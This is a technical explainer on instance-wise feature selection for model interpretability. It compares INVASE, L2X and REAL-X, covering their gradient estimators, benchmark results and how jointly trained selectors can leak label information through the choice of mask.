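In reinforcement learning, this estimate is called a policy gradient. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and here the action is the choice of a mask. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) lists other names for the estimate, including the score function estimator, the likelihood ratio method and REINFORCE. The same method lets INVASE penalise the number of selected features directly. That number jumps whenever a feature is added or removed, but its average is the sum of the selection probabilities, which changes continuously.

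The update has a simple form if the selector computes a raw score $a_i$ for each feature and turns it into a probability with the logistic function, the usual choice. Then

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi(m \mid x)}{\partial a_i} = m_i - \pi_i(x).$$

Consider again the input (1, 1), with both selection probabilities at 0.5 and an accurate predictor and baseline. If the coin tosses give the mask (1, 0), the loss is 0.31 and the factors are 0.5 and −0.5. Training moves against the gradient, so it lowers the first feature's score and raises the second's. Any mask with a positive loss becomes less likely after it is drawn, even (1, 0), which is one of the two best masks, but masks with higher losses become less likely by a larger amount. The mask that hides both features has a loss of 0.80, and drawing it raises both scores by more than twice as much as drawing (1, 0) changes them. Averaged over the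 four equally likely masks, both scores rise.

### Why the baseline only reduces noise

When gradient updates often point the wrong way, training needs many of them for the errors to average out. *Gradient Estimation and Variance Reduction in Stochastic and Deterministic Models* (2024) notes that score-function estimates tend to have much higher variance than estimates that differentiate through the sampling step. A baseline is a standard way to reduce this variance, and in INVASE it removes noise that comes from the label.

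Suppose a patient's full record implies a 90% chance of label 1, but this patient has label 0. Even if the selected features carry all the relevant information, the predictor's loss is $-\log 0.1$, or about 2.3. Without a correction, the selector would learn to avoid a good mask. The baseline network also gives the true label a probability of 0.1, so subtracting its loss leaves only the penalty.

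The subtraction doesn't change the average update. The baseline's loss, written $\beta(x,y) = -\log b_y(x)$, is the same for every mask, so its contribution to the gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{M}\big[\beta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(M \mid x)\big] = \beta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_m \pi(m \mid x) = \beta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The baseline doesn't change the selector's expected gradient, because the probabilities of all masks always add up to one and a constant has zero gradient. A badly trained baseline could slow the selector's training, but it would not change the objective. Covert and colleagues also describe the baseline as serving mainly to reduce variance, and conclude that INVASE explains the predictor.

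Other baselines could reduce the noise further. Keane and Gao (2022), in *Variance Reduction for Score Functions Using Optimal Baselines*, found that a value function, which here would be the average cost over masks for the current input, usually does about as well as the best possible baseline. INVASE instead subtracts the loss with every feature visible, which ignores the penalty and the typical effect of hiding features. In the two-feature example, the full input determines the label, so an accurate baseline has a loss of zero and subtracting it changes nothing. Subtracting the average cost of 0.45 would cut the variance of each score's update by about 87%. The mask (1, 0), whose cost is below average, would then become more likely after being sampled.

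### One round of training

Each round updates all three networks:

1. Draw a batch of examples with their labels.
2. Run the selector on each complete input to get one probability per feature.
3. Toss a biased coin for each feature to get a mask for each example.
4. Run the predictor on the masked inputs and masks, and the baseline on the complete inputs.
5. For each example, subtract the baseline's loss from the predictor's and add $\lambda$ times the number of visible features.
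6. Multiply this cost by $\nabla_\theta \log \pi(m \mid x)$, average over the batch, and move the selector a small step in the opposite direction.
7. Update the predictor by ordinary backpropagation on the same masked inputs.
8. Update the baseline in the same way on the complete inputs.

The baseline is used only during training. For a new input, a single run of the selector gives each feature's selection probability, and features with a probability above 0.5 count as selected. The predictor can then classify the input from those features.

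In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) ran the published INVASE code with two hidden layers per network, 100 units wide in the selector and 200 in the predictor, for 10,000 training epochs in batches of 1,000. Training on 10,000 examples with 11 features and then selecting features for another 10,000 took an hour and 19 minutes. L2X, INVASE's closest predecessor, took three seconds on the same hardware. Ellinson and colleagues attribute INVASE's slowness to its use of REINFORCE.

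### L2X and the fixed number of features

L2X is the method that Chen and colleagues introduced in *Learning to Explain*. It explains an existing model, so $Y$ is a label drawn from that model's output probabilities. The user chooses a number of features $k$, and L2X looks for the selection of that size with the greatest mutual information with $Y$. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Chen and colleagues write it as

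$$I(X_S; Y) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(Y \mid X_S)\big] + \text{constant}.$$

Learning to Explain (L2X) proves that the best selection for an input $x$ is the set $S$ of $k$ features with the lowest average value of $-\log p(Y \mid x_S)$. INVASE's divergence equals this average plus a term that doesn't depend on the selection, so the two criteria rank sets of equal size identically if they use the same label. Yoon and colleagues list the objective as one of three differences between the methods, but the other two matter more: how each method sets the number of features, and how it estimates a gradient despite the sampling step.

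Since $p(Y \mid x_S)$ is unknown, L2X trains a network $g$ to approximate it. For any $g$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(Y \mid X_S)\big] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log g(Y \mid X_S)\big],$$

with equality when $g$ gives the right probabilities. L2X raises the right-hand side by adjusting $g$ and the selector together, so it also uses joint training. The network $g$ is a surrogate, because its targets are an existing model's outputs. It receives zeros in place of hidden features and, unlike INVASE's predictor, no separate mask.

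Chen and colleagues considered training the selector with REINFORCE but preferred a continuous relaxation because it had shown lower variance in practice. In their method, L2X, the selector gives each feature a score. To draw one feature, L2X adds random noise to every score, divides the results by a number called the temperature, and applies the softmax function, which turns them into positive weights that sum to one. With noisy scores of 1, 0.8 and 0.1, a temperature of 1 gives weights of about 0.45, 0.37 and 0.18. The temperature of 0.1 that they used gives about 0.88, 0.12 and almost zero, which is close to choosing only the first feature.

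L2X makes $k$ such draws and keeps each feature's largest weight, which gives an approximate mask with at most $k$ entries near one. Multiplying the input by this mask scales features down instead of removing them, so small changes in the scores produce small changes in the masked input. Gradients can therefore flow from the loss through $g$ and the mask to the selector. After training, L2X drops the noise and picks the $k$ features with the highest scores.

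Chen and colleagues tested L2X on a convolutional network that classified film reviews as positive or negative. When they kept ten words per review and blanked the rest, the network's classification matched the one it gave for the full review in 90.8% of cases. People who saw only the ten words agreed with the network on 84.4% of 500 reviews, compared with 83.3% for people who read the whole reviews. On images of the digits 3 and 8, keeping four of 49 patches preserved another network's classification in 95.8% of cases.

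These figures measure how well the selected words or patches reproduce the network's prediction. Since L2X learns from the network's predictions on complete inputs, it could score well by selecting words that fit the prediction, whether or not those words caused it.

The fixed $k$ is L2X's main limitation. If one input has three relevant features and another has five, L2X will return too many features for the first or too few for the second, whatever $k$ is. INVASE was designed to avoid this, and its main experiments compare the methods on data where the number of relevant features varies between inputs.

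### Artificial data with known answers

Yoon and colleagues generated six datasets, Syn1 to Syn6, each with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples. Every input had 11 features drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The label was random, with a probability that depended on a few of the features.

| Dataset | Features that determine the label |
|---|---|
| Syn1 | 1 and 2, through their product |
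| Syn2 | 3 to 6, through the sum of their squares |
| Syn3 | 7 to 10, through a sum of four different functions |
| Syn4 | As in Syn1 if feature 11 is negative, otherwise as in Syn2 |
| Syn5 | As in Syn1 if feature 11 is negative, otherwise as in Syn3 |
| Syn6 | As in Syn2 if feature 11 is negative, otherwise as in Syn3 |

In the last three datasets, feature 11 is a control-flow feature. It decides which other features determine the label, so it counts as relevant for every input. Ellinson and colleagues found that the published formula for Syn3 differs from the code. The formula contains $\sin(2X_7)$, which oscillates several times over the feature's usual range, whereas the code uses $\sin(0.2X_7)$, which is almost linear there.

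The true positive rate is the share of relevant features that a method selects, and the false discovery rate is the share of its selected features that are irrelevant. In a second version of the experiment, Yoon and colleagues added 89 pure noise features, bringing the total to 100. The table gives the true positive rate followed by the false discovery rate, both as percentages.

| Dataset | INVASE, 11 features | L2X, 11 features | INVASE, 100 features | L2X, 100 features |
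|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syn1 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 6.1 / 93.9 |
| Syn2 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 81.4 / 18.6 |
| Syn3 | 92.0 / 0 | 69.4 / 30.6 | 100 / 0 | 57.7 / 42.3 |
| Syn4 | 99.8 / 10.3 | 79.5 / 21.8 | 66.3 / 40.5 | 48.5 / 46.4 |
| Syn5 | 84.8 / 1.1 | 74.8 / 26.3 | 73.2 / 23.7 | 35.4 / 60.8 |
| Syn6 | 90.1 / 7.4 | 83.3 / 16.7 | 90.5 / 15.4 | 66.3 / 33.7 |

INVASE matched or beat L2X in every comparison. With 11 features, a global method that ranks features with an ensemble of decision trees made no selection errors on Syn1 to Syn3, beating INVASE on Syn3. But it found no more than 60% of the relevant features on the three datasets where relevance varies between inputs. On those datasets, LIME found at most about half, and a method that uses Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over the orders in which features can be added, found 63% to 71%. Adding more noise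 features hurt INVASE badly on Syn4, where it missed a third of the relevant features and four in ten of its selections were wrong.

The comparison with L2X depends partly on $k$, so Yoon and colleagues tried three values of $k$ on Syn4 and Syn5, splitting each dataset by the sign of feature 11. Inputs have three relevant features when feature 11 is negative and five otherwise.

| Inputs | INVASE | L2X, $k=3$ | L2X, $k=4$ | L2X, $k=5$ |
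|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syn4, feature 11 negative | 99.5 / 24.6 | 71.1 / 28.9 | 81.0 / 39.2 | 89.9 / 46.0 |
| Syn4, otherwise | 100 / 0.4 | 57.2 / 4.6 | 74.9 / 6.3 | 84.6 / 15.4 |
| Syn5, feature 11 negative | 69.2 / 1.6 | 65.5 / 34.5 | 76.2 / 42.9 | 87.5 / 47.5 |
| Syn5, otherwise | 99.8 / 0.6 | 55.4 / 7.7 | 72.4 / 9.4 | 82.1 / 17.9 |

Some of L2X's errors are unavoidable because $k$ is fixed. With $k = 3$, no method can find more than 60% of five relevant features, and L2X found 57.2% in Syn4. With $k = 5$, at least 40% of the selections must be wrong when only three features are relevant, and 46.0% of L2X's were wrong. INVASE adapted to both groups without a preset number of features, but in Syn4 it still selected roughly one irrelevant feature for every three relevant ones when feature 11 was negative.

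INVASE's 69.2% in Syn5 is close to two thirds because it almost never selected feature 11 when that feature was negative. Yoon and colleagues explain that the two groups in Syn5 share no relevant features apart from feature 11, so the predictor can in effect develop one subnetwork for features 1 and 2 and another for features 7 to 10. Once the predictor receives features 1 and 2, it doesn't need feature 11, although the selector needs it to decide which features to pass on. Someone who reads the selection as an explanation would therefore miss the feature that determines which rule applies. INVASE also omitted control-flow features in later tests by Jethani and colleagues and by Ellinson and colleagues.

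The scores also depend on a good choice of $\lambda$. Ellinson and colleagues report that the original experiments used 0.1 and that this value works well with 11 features. But a user with real data has no list of correct features and would normally choose the $\lambda$ that gives the best predictions. In their runs, this would have meant using 0.45 or 0.95, which gave worse selections. With 100 features, they chose 1.2 by ordinary tuning, although 0.6 gave better selections. On Syn1, a score that combines the two error rates was 0 out of 100 with 1.2 and 100 with 0.6.

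The features in these datasets are independent, so the experiment can't test how well INVASE handles correlated features. It also can't show whether the predictor follows the conditional or the marginal rule, because conditional and marginal marginalisation give identical results when features are independent. The two error rates are calculated only by comparing the selected features with the true list, so they don't depend on whether the predictor's probabilities are correct.

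### From selection to prediction

Yoon and colleagues also used INVASE to prepare data for another model. On the 100-feature datasets, they let each method select features and then trained a new three-layer network on those features. They measured its accuracy by the AUROC, the probability that a random case with label 1 gets a higher score than a random case with label 0. Guessing gives 0.5. For comparison, they trained one network on all 100 features and another on only the features that are truly relevant to at least some inputs.

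| Dataset | All 100 features | True global list | INVASE | L2X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syn1 | 0.578 | 0.686 | 0.690 | 0.498 |
| Syn4 | 0.558 | 0.774 | 0.787 | 0.678 |
| Syn5 | 0.662 | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.709 |
| Syn6 | 0.692 | 0.858 | 0.877 | 0.827 |

The noise features caused severe overfitting: the network learned accidental patterns in its training examples. Removing them helped a great deal. On Syn4 and Syn6, INVASE's selections gave better predictions than the true global list, which Yoon and colleagues take as evidence that choosing features for each input has benefits of its own.

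This is surprising for Syn4, because with 100 features INVASE missed a third of the relevant ones and selected many irrelevant ones. Giving the network fewer features at a time may have reduced overfitting. But the new network's input also showed which positions were blank. The selector had chosen those positions using the complete input, so the pattern of blanks may have helped to predict the label.

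### Patient records

The last experiments used two medical datasets. MAGGIC, a collection of heart-failure studies, has 40,409 patients and 31 features, and the task was to predict death from any cause within three or five years. The second dataset, which Yoon and colleagues call PLCO, combines an American cancer-screening trial with a European trial of prostate-cancer screening. It has 38,001 patients and 106 features, and the task was to predict death from prostate cancer within five or ten years.

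On MAGGIC, the average selection probability was 42.5%, or about 13 of the 31 features per patient. It was 53.2% for patients with diabetes and 39.3% for those without. INVASE also adapted its selections to individual patients, but an unreliable selector would produce differences too, and nobody knows which features mattered for each patient.

Yoon and colleagues acknowledged this difficulty and judged the selections by predictive performance instead. The table compares the AUROCs of INVASE, a model that used every feature, L2X, and the best of the other selection methods for each task.

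| Task | INVASE | All features | L2X | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGGIC, 3 years | 0.722 | 0.720 | 0.609 | 0.692 |
| MAGGIC, 5 years | 0.740 | 0.730 | 0.607 | 0.723 |
| PLCO, 5 years | 0.637 | 0.629 | 0.558 | 0.632 |
| PLCO, 10 years | 0.673 | 0.657 | 0.583 | 0.658 |

INVASE had the highest score on every task. Its advantage over using all features ranged from 0.002 to 0.016, and the scores carried margins of 0.005 to 0.008, so the smallest gain is not clear evidence of an improvement. Its lead over L2X was much larger. On every task, the second-best method was a global one, which selects the same features for every patient, and it also beat L2X.

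Prediction from the masked records was thus at least as good as prediction from the full ones. But a masked record contains a pattern of gaps as well as the visible measurements, and the selector used all 31 or 106 features to set that pattern. A doctor who collected only the selected measurements might not get the same accuracy, because choosing them required the complete record.

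## What goes wrong when the mask depends on the input

A selector that reads the whole patient record can pass on information through which measurements it chooses, as well as through their values. We can see how this affects a jointly trained predictor by repeating the earlier calculation of the best masked predictor without assuming that the mask is independent of the input.

### The best predictor under a selector

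Hold the selector fixed, and let $\pi(m \mid x)$ be the probability that it chooses mask $m$ for input $x$. The predictor's average loss is

$$\sum_m P(M=m)\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log f_Y(X \odot m,\, m) \,\big|\, M=m\big].$$

Each term now averages only over the inputs for which the selector chose $m$. As noted earlier, the best output is therefore

$$f^*(x \odot m,\, m) = p(Y \mid X_S = x_S,\, M = m).$$

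Bayes' rule shows how far this is from $p(y \mid x_S)$, which is what conditional marginalisation of the true probabilities gives:

$$p(y \mid x_S, M=m) = p(y \mid x_S)\cdot\frac{P(M=m \mid x_S, y)}{P(M=m \mid x_S)}.$$

The selector from the previous section reveals a blood-sugar reading for 95% of patients with diabetes and 5% of everyone else. If the label is diabetes, 10% of patients have it, and no other feature is visible, then conditional marginalisation gives a 10% chance of diabetes when the reading is missing. The fraction in the formula is $0.05/0.86$, so the jointly trained predictor gives about 0.6%. That is the correct probability for patients whose reading this selector hides, but the drop from 10% comes entirely from how the selector chooses which readings to hide, since there are no remaining features.

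If the selector sees the input but not the label, we can also write the best output as a weighted average:

$$p(y \mid x_S, M=m) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\pi(m \mid X)\,p(y \mid X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\pi(m \mid X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]}.$$

The average is over the same inputs as in conditional marginalisation, but it gives more weight to inputs for which the selector is likely to choose this mask.

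This also changes what the selector learns. INVASE was meant to minimise the divergence between $p(Y \mid X)$ and $p(Y \mid X_S)$. With the best predictor, it instead minimises the divergence between $p(Y \mid X)$ and $p(Y \mid X_S, M)$, which a selector can reduce by making the mask informative. Covert and colleagues warn that this may invalidate the interpretation of INVASE as minimising the intended divergence.

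### Which dependent masks are harmless

The jointly trained predictor agrees with conditional marginalisation exactly when the fraction in Bayes' rule equals 1 for every possible label, that is, when the label and the choice of this mask are independent given the visible values. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) calls a violation of this condition label leakage and proves the equivalence by the same rearrangement.

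Masks that are independent of the input always satisfy the condition, but so do masks whose probability depends only on the features they reveal. $\pi(m \mid X)$ is then the same for every input that shares the visible values, so it cancels in the weighted average.

For example, in the dataset whose label is 1 only when both features are 1, suppose a selector always reveals the first feature and reveals the second only if the first is 1. The mask is (1, 0) when the first feature is 0 and (1, 1) when it is 1, so it depends strongly on the input. But both masks reveal the first feature, so the mask adds no information to the revealed values. The predictor's outputs therefore equal those of conditional marginalisation, and it predicts every label correctly from an average of 1.5 features. Oosterhuis and colleagues build a general method on this principle. Their selector reveals features in stages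 and bases each choice only on the values it has already revealed.

The equality can hold even when this condition fails. Suppose the input is two independent fair bits and the label equals the first. A selector shows only the first bit when the second is 1, and shows nothing otherwise. An empty mask then reveals that the hidden second bit is 0. The best prediction for an empty mask is still 0.5, because the second bit has no bearing on the label. Oosterhuis and colleagues call this kind of disclosure feature leakage and also count it as a fault, because the mask gives away information about a feature it supposedly excludes. They prove that a selector avoids both kinds of leakage if and only if the probability of each mask depends only on the values it reveals.

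Statisticians classify naturally missing values in a similar way. *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values* summarises the three cases distinguished by Rubin (1976) and later work. Values are "missing completely at random" if the gaps have nothing to do with the data, "missing at random" if the gaps depend only on observed values, and "missing not at random" otherwise. Independent masks belong to the first case, and a selector whose mask probabilities depend only on revealed features belongs to the second.

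The analogy needs care because statisticians may count the label among the observed values. Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima (2026), in *Prediction with Missing Data*, describe a model that predicts severe brain injury from a patient's use of anticoagulants. An injured patient may be unable to say which drugs they take, so a missing answer is evidence of an injury. If the training data record every patient's injury status, these gaps can qualify as missing at random because they depend on an observed value, but they still carry information about the label. Catoire and colleagues therefore define a separate condition for prediction, the same conditional independence as above. A selector that never sees the label avoids this complication.

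Informative gaps are useful when the only goal is prediction. Catoire and colleagues point out that a predictor that uses them can have a lower error than one that ignores them, and in their simulations it does whenever the two predictions differ. The advantage can disappear if the reasons for the gaps change after training. *Sharing pattern submodels for prediction with missing values* (2022) adds that the best predictor may depend on the mask even when the label doesn't depend on it directly. In INVASE, for example, the mask doesn't affect a patient's health, but it depends on the record, which is related to the patient's health.

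The condition for harmless masks is hard to meet for a selector that sees everything. Suppose there are two features, every combination of their values can occur, and the selector must reveal exactly one. To avoid leakage, the probability of revealing the first feature may depend only on $x_1$, and the probability of revealing the second only on $x_2$. The two must add up to one:

$$a(x_1) + b(x_2) = 1.$$

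Changing $x_1$ doesn't change $b(x_2)$, so it can't change $a(x_1)$ either. Both probabilities are therefore constants, and the selector's choice can't depend on the input. Oosterhuis and colleagues prove this for any number of features. A method that uses the whole input to pick one feature for each input must therefore leak some information about the features it hides.

### A wrong selection that costs less

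Leakage matters more because joint training can encourage it, as the example with two fair bits shows. The label again equals the first bit, so a correct selector always reveals that bit and nothing else. The predictor then makes no errors, and the loss is $\lambda$, the penalty for one feature.

Another selector could reveal only the second bit when the label is 1 and nothing when the label is 0, because it sees the first bit. The second bit is irrelevant, but a jointly trained predictor can infer the label from whether that bit is revealed, so it also makes no errors. The selector reveals one feature for half of the inputs, so the average penalty is $\lambda/2$.

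The table compares four selectors. The middle column gives the loss with the best jointly trained predictor, and the last column gives the loss with a predictor that outputs $p(y \mid x_S)$.

| What the selector reveals | Cost in joint training | Cost with $p(y \mid x_S)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Always the first bit | $\lambda$ | $\lambda$ |
| The second bit if the label is 1, otherwise nothing | $\lambda/2$ | $0.69 + \lambda/2$ |
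| The first bit if it is 1, otherwise nothing | $\lambda/2$ | $0.35 + \lambda/2$ |
| Nothing | 0.69 | 0.69 |

With the conditional probabilities, the correct selector has the lowest cost for any $\lambda$ below 0.69. In joint training, the leaking selector has a lower cost for every positive $\lambda$, because both selectors allow perfect prediction and the leaking one always reveals half as many features.

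The selector in the third row leaks too, because an empty mask now means 0. The joint objective has the same value for this selector as for the one that reveals the irrelevant bit, so it doesn't favour the feature that determines the label.

L2X fixes the number of selected features instead of penalising it, but this doesn't solve the problem. With $k=1$, a selector that shows the first bit for label 1 and the second bit for label 0 allows predictions as accurate as one that always shows the first bit, so the two score equally on the L2X objective.

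A mask can also convey information in combination with the values it reveals. In an example from Oosterhuis and colleagues, the label is the sum of two independent fair bits, so a correct prediction should require both.

| Input | What the selector reveals | Label |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | The first bit, which is 1 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | The second bit, which is 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | The second bit, which is 0 | 1 |
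| (0, 0) | Nothing | 0 |

Each input produces a different masked input, so the predictor can recover both bits and the label without error. The selector reveals 0.75 features on average instead of two.

The training objective rewards leaks like these. *Explainability as statistical inference* (Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues, 2022) shows that INVASE and L2X can both be seen as fitting one probabilistic model by maximum likelihood, with the mask as an unobserved variable. The likelihood measures how well the selector and predictor together account for the labels. A pair that passes label information through the mask can score as well as a pair that uses the right features, and the penalty then favours whichever pair reveals fewer features.

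### One feature is enough to name a class

Jethani and colleagues prove that this problem, which they call encoding, extends well beyond small examples. Encoding occurs when the choice of features carries information about the label that the features' values don't. Their first lemma assumes that the input fully determines the label, that there are no more classes than features, and that the penalty grows with the number of selected features. Under these assumptions, the selector reveals at most one feature for each input at the optimum of joint training.

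In the proof, the mask encodes the class. With $D$ features, there are $D$ masks that reveal exactly one feature, so if there are at most $D$ classes, each class can have its own mask. The selector determines the class from the full input and reveals the feature assigned to that class. The predictor then identifies the class from the mask, without using the revealed feature's value.

An optimal selector never reveals more than one feature of an input. If a selector and predictor reveal two or more features for some inputs, we can leave the empty masks as they are and replace every other mask with the single-feature mask for the input's class. The new masks give perfect predictions, so the prediction error doesn't rise for any input. The penalty falls for the inputs that used to reveal two or more features, so the original pair wasn't optimal.

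Each handwritten digit image in the standard dataset has 784 pixels and one of ten labels. The code needs only ten of those pixels, one for each label, and they can be anywhere, including the empty corners. L2X came close to this solution in practice, classifying most digits correctly from a single pixel.

Real labels are rarely certain, so Jethani and colleagues extend the idea to probabilities. Each mask can stand for a whole list of class probabilities. The number of different masks that reveal at most $J$ features is

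$$\sum_{i=0}^{J} \binom{D}{i},$$

and the selector can transmit that many different predictions. In MAGGIC, the heart-failure dataset with 31 features, there are $1 + 31 + 465 = 497$ masks with two features or fewer. Spread evenly between 0 and 1, these could give any patient's risk of death to within about 0.1 percentage points, without the predictor using a single measurement. This result shows only that such a code exists. Whether it is the cheapest solution depends on $\lambda$ and on how much the real measurements could contribute.

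### Features that decide which rule applies

Encoding can also leave a relevant feature out of a selection that still looks sensible. Jethani and colleagues illustrate this with eleven independent, normally distributed features. The label depends on features 1 to 8 if feature 11, the control-flow feature, is zero or above, and on features 4 to 10 if it is negative.

A correct selector reveals feature 11 and the eight or seven features that the rule uses. The sign of feature 11 determines which set the rule uses, so a predictor that receives features 1 to 8 can infer that feature 11 was not negative. Leaving out feature 11 therefore loses no accuracy and, since both signs are equally likely, lowers the average penalty from $8.5\lambda$ to $7.5\lambda$.

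A predictor that used only the values of features 1 to 8 could not do this. Write $F_A$ for the rule that uses features 1 to 8 and $F_B$ for the other. Without feature 11, either rule might apply, and conditional marginalisation gives

$$p(y \mid x_1,\dots,x_8) = \tfrac12 F_A(y \mid x_1,\dots,x_8) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[F_B(y \mid x_4,\dots,x_8, X_9, X_{10})\big].$$

The jointly trained predictor outputs $F_A$ alone, because the mask rules out the second term.

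The second lemma generalises this to any label that follows a decision tree, in which tests on the features determine which of several rules applies. If each rule uses a different set of features, the joint training loss is lower when the selector leaves out the features that appear only in the tests. The proof compares a selector that reveals every feature on the path through the tree with one that reveals only the features of the final rule. Both allow equally good predictions, but the second has a smaller penalty. The proof considers only these two selectors, so others may achieve an even lower loss.

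Jethani and colleagues give a hypothetical medical case. A high blood level of the protein troponin indicates heart damage. For a patient with chest pain and abnormal troponin, doctors would use cardiac imaging to judge how severe the disease is. If troponin is normal, the pain may have another cause, and a chest X-ray may be more useful for predicting the patient's risk of death. A jointly trained selector could reveal the cardiac imaging for one patient and the X-ray for the other, and never reveal troponin. Each selection would look medically reasonable, but a doctor who read them would not learn that the troponin result determined which test mattered.

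Ellinson and colleagues show that the rules don't have to use different features. They call a feature a switch feature if it affects the label only through the range it falls in. Suppose a café's profit depends on coffee and tea sales differently below 20°C than above it. The selector can reveal the temperature on cold days and hide it on warm ones, and the predictor can treat a missing temperature as "warm". The predictions stay the same, and the selector avoids the penalty $\lambda$ on every warm day.

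The saving is largest if the selector hides the feature when its value is in its most common range. Joint training can therefore miss a switch feature at least as often as that range occurs, with no loss of accuracy. In the artificial datasets Syn4 to Syn6, feature 11 is negative half of the time, so this rate is 50%. Over 20 runs on each dataset, INVASE identified feature 11 as relevant for about 51% of inputs. Ellinson and colleagues calculated that if INVASE had always selected feature 11, it would have found at least 99.8% of the relevant features in each dataset, so nearly all of its omissions were of feature 11.

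In the original experiments on Syn5, INVASE selected feature 11 almost only when it was positive. The same kind of code would explain this, with a missing feature 11 meaning "negative". It is not the solution that selects the fewest features, because the two rules in Syn5 use different features and the selector could have left out feature 11 for every input.

### Imperfect training as a defence

These results describe the optimum, which neural networks seldom reach. A defender of joint training could argue that real selectors are too limited, or real training too imprecise, to find such codes. Ellinson and colleagues prove that a leaking solution with a lower objective value exists, but they note that training may miss it by settling in a local minimum, where every small change raises the objective.

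A calculation with the two fair bits shows how that can happen. Suppose the selector nearly always reveals the first bit, as it should, but occasionally reveals nothing. If these empty masks are equally common for both labels, the best prediction for them is 0.5, with a loss of 0.69. Revealing the bit adds a penalty of only 0.1 when $\lambda = 0.1$, so training pushes the selector back towards the correct selection. Hiding the bit for label 1 lowers the total loss only if label 1 accounts for more than $e^{-\lambda}$ of the empty masks, about 90%. A run that has reached the correct selection may therefore stay there.

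With $\lambda = 0.5$ the threshold falls to 61%, so the barrier is much lower for users who raise the penalty to get shorter explanations. Training also has to get near the correct selection first, and whether it does seems to vary. On Syn4 with 11 features, Yoon and colleagues' run of INVASE found nearly all the relevant features, including feature 11, but later runs by Ellinson and colleagues often missed feature 11.

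Limiting the selector is less promising, because a leak can be as easy to compute as a correct selection. In the tree example, the selector must use the sign of feature 11 to choose between the two sets of features, whether or not it then reveals feature 11. In the two-bit example, the selector can leak just by making the probability of selecting the second bit rise with the first bit. A selector too weak to respond to the input couldn't leak, but it would choose the same features for every input, which defeats the purpose of instance-wise selection. Jethani and colleagues saw INVASE come close to this on handwritten digits, where it chose much the same pixels for every image. They attribute this to poor optimisation with so many features.

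There is also direct evidence that selectors learn to leak. Oosterhuis and colleagues constructed a problem with ten random bits, small enough that they could approximate the lowest error any selector can achieve without leakage for a given average number of selected features. L2X and INVASE had errors below this limit. Both were trained on all 1,024 possible inputs, which made codes easy to learn. Oosterhuis and colleagues suggest that on other data with a separate test set, leakage may instead cause overfitting, since a code that fits the training examples may not work on new ones.

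Better optimisation may make the problem worse. Jethani and colleagues developed a method with a less noisy gradient estimate. To check that its results did not come only from the new optimisation procedure, they also built a jointly trained version that used the same procedure. This version selected the control-flow feature for 25% to 35% of inputs, compared with 38% to 47% for INVASE, even though its penalty per feature was no higher. This is only weak evidence, because the version may differ from INVASE in other ways, but it agrees with the lemma, which implies that a perfectly trained selector would never choose that feature. Jethani and colleagues also consider producing many jointly trained models and keeping the one whose selections do best under independent evaluation, but they conclude that this would work only to the extent that training had failed to optimise its objective.

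## Training the predictor separately from the selector

Encoding the label in the mask helps a selector only if the predictor learns to decode it. Jethani and colleagues therefore designed REAL-X so that the predictor never trains on the selector's masks. The predictor trains on random masks that keep or hide each feature with equal probability, and the selector has to find features that let this predictor perform well, without being able to influence how it is trained.

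### Two objectives

Let $R$ be a mask that keeps each feature with probability 0.5, regardless of the input. The predictor $f$ minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{X,Y}\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[-\log f_Y(X \odot R,\, R)\big],$$

and the selector, with internal numbers $\theta$, minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{X,Y}\,\mathbb{E}_{M \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid X)}\big[-\log f_Y(X \odot M,\, M) + \lambda\,|M|\big].$$

Both formulas contain $f$, but only the first one changes it. One training step goes as follows:

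1. Draw a batch of examples with their labels.
2. Toss a fair coin for each feature, hide the features that lost, and update the predictor on the result.
3. Run the selector on the complete inputs and sample a mask for each.
4. Run the predictor on the inputs under these masks, and use its loss plus the penalty to update the selector alone.

The coin-toss masks are independent of the data, and every mask has positive probability, so the earlier proof applies. The best predictor outputs $p(y \mid x_S)$ for every subset. For an input $x$, the selector's average loss is then

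$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x_S)\big) + \lambda\,|S| + H(Y \mid X = x).$$

The last term doesn't depend on the selection. The selector therefore minimises the divergence that INVASE was meant to minimise.

One can also finish training the predictor before starting on the selector. Jethani and colleagues compared the two schedules on three artificial datasets, and the AUROC of the resulting selections differed by at most 0.004.

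### REBAR gradients

REAL-X still samples masks from the selector, so it has to estimate the selector's gradient. It uses REBAR (Tucker et al., 2017), which gives a less noisy estimate than the policy gradient used in INVASE.

REBAR works with relaxed masks, whose entries lie between zero and one, as in L2X. For each sampled mask $m$ it uses two of them. The first, $z$, is the relaxed mask that becomes $m$ when every entry is rounded. The second, $\tilde z$, is a fresh draw from all the relaxed masks that round to the same $m$. If $h(m)$ is the predictor's loss under mask $m$, the estimate is

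$$\hat g = \big[h(m) - h(\tilde z)\big]\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(m \mid x) + \nabla_\theta h(z) - \nabla_\theta h(\tilde z).$$

The first term is a policy gradient with a baseline. Since $\tilde z$ is close to $m$, the two losses usually nearly cancel, which leaves little noise. Unlike INVASE's baseline, this one varies with the mask, so subtracting it shifts the average update, and the last two terms correct for this. Backpropagation can compute those terms because relaxed masks change smoothly with $\theta$.

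The correction is exact on average for any differentiable predictor, even one that has never trained on fractional masks, though poor outputs for such masks add noise. The penalty needs no correction because its exact average is known.

### The two-bit example again

In the example with two fair bits, the leaking selector encoded the label by showing or hiding the irrelevant second bit. A predictor trained on coin-toss masks outputs 0.5 whenever the first bit is hidden, so the leaking selector now has a penalised loss of $0.693 + \lambda/2$. The correct selection has a penalised loss of $\lambda$, which is the lowest of any selection when $\lambda$ is below 0.693.

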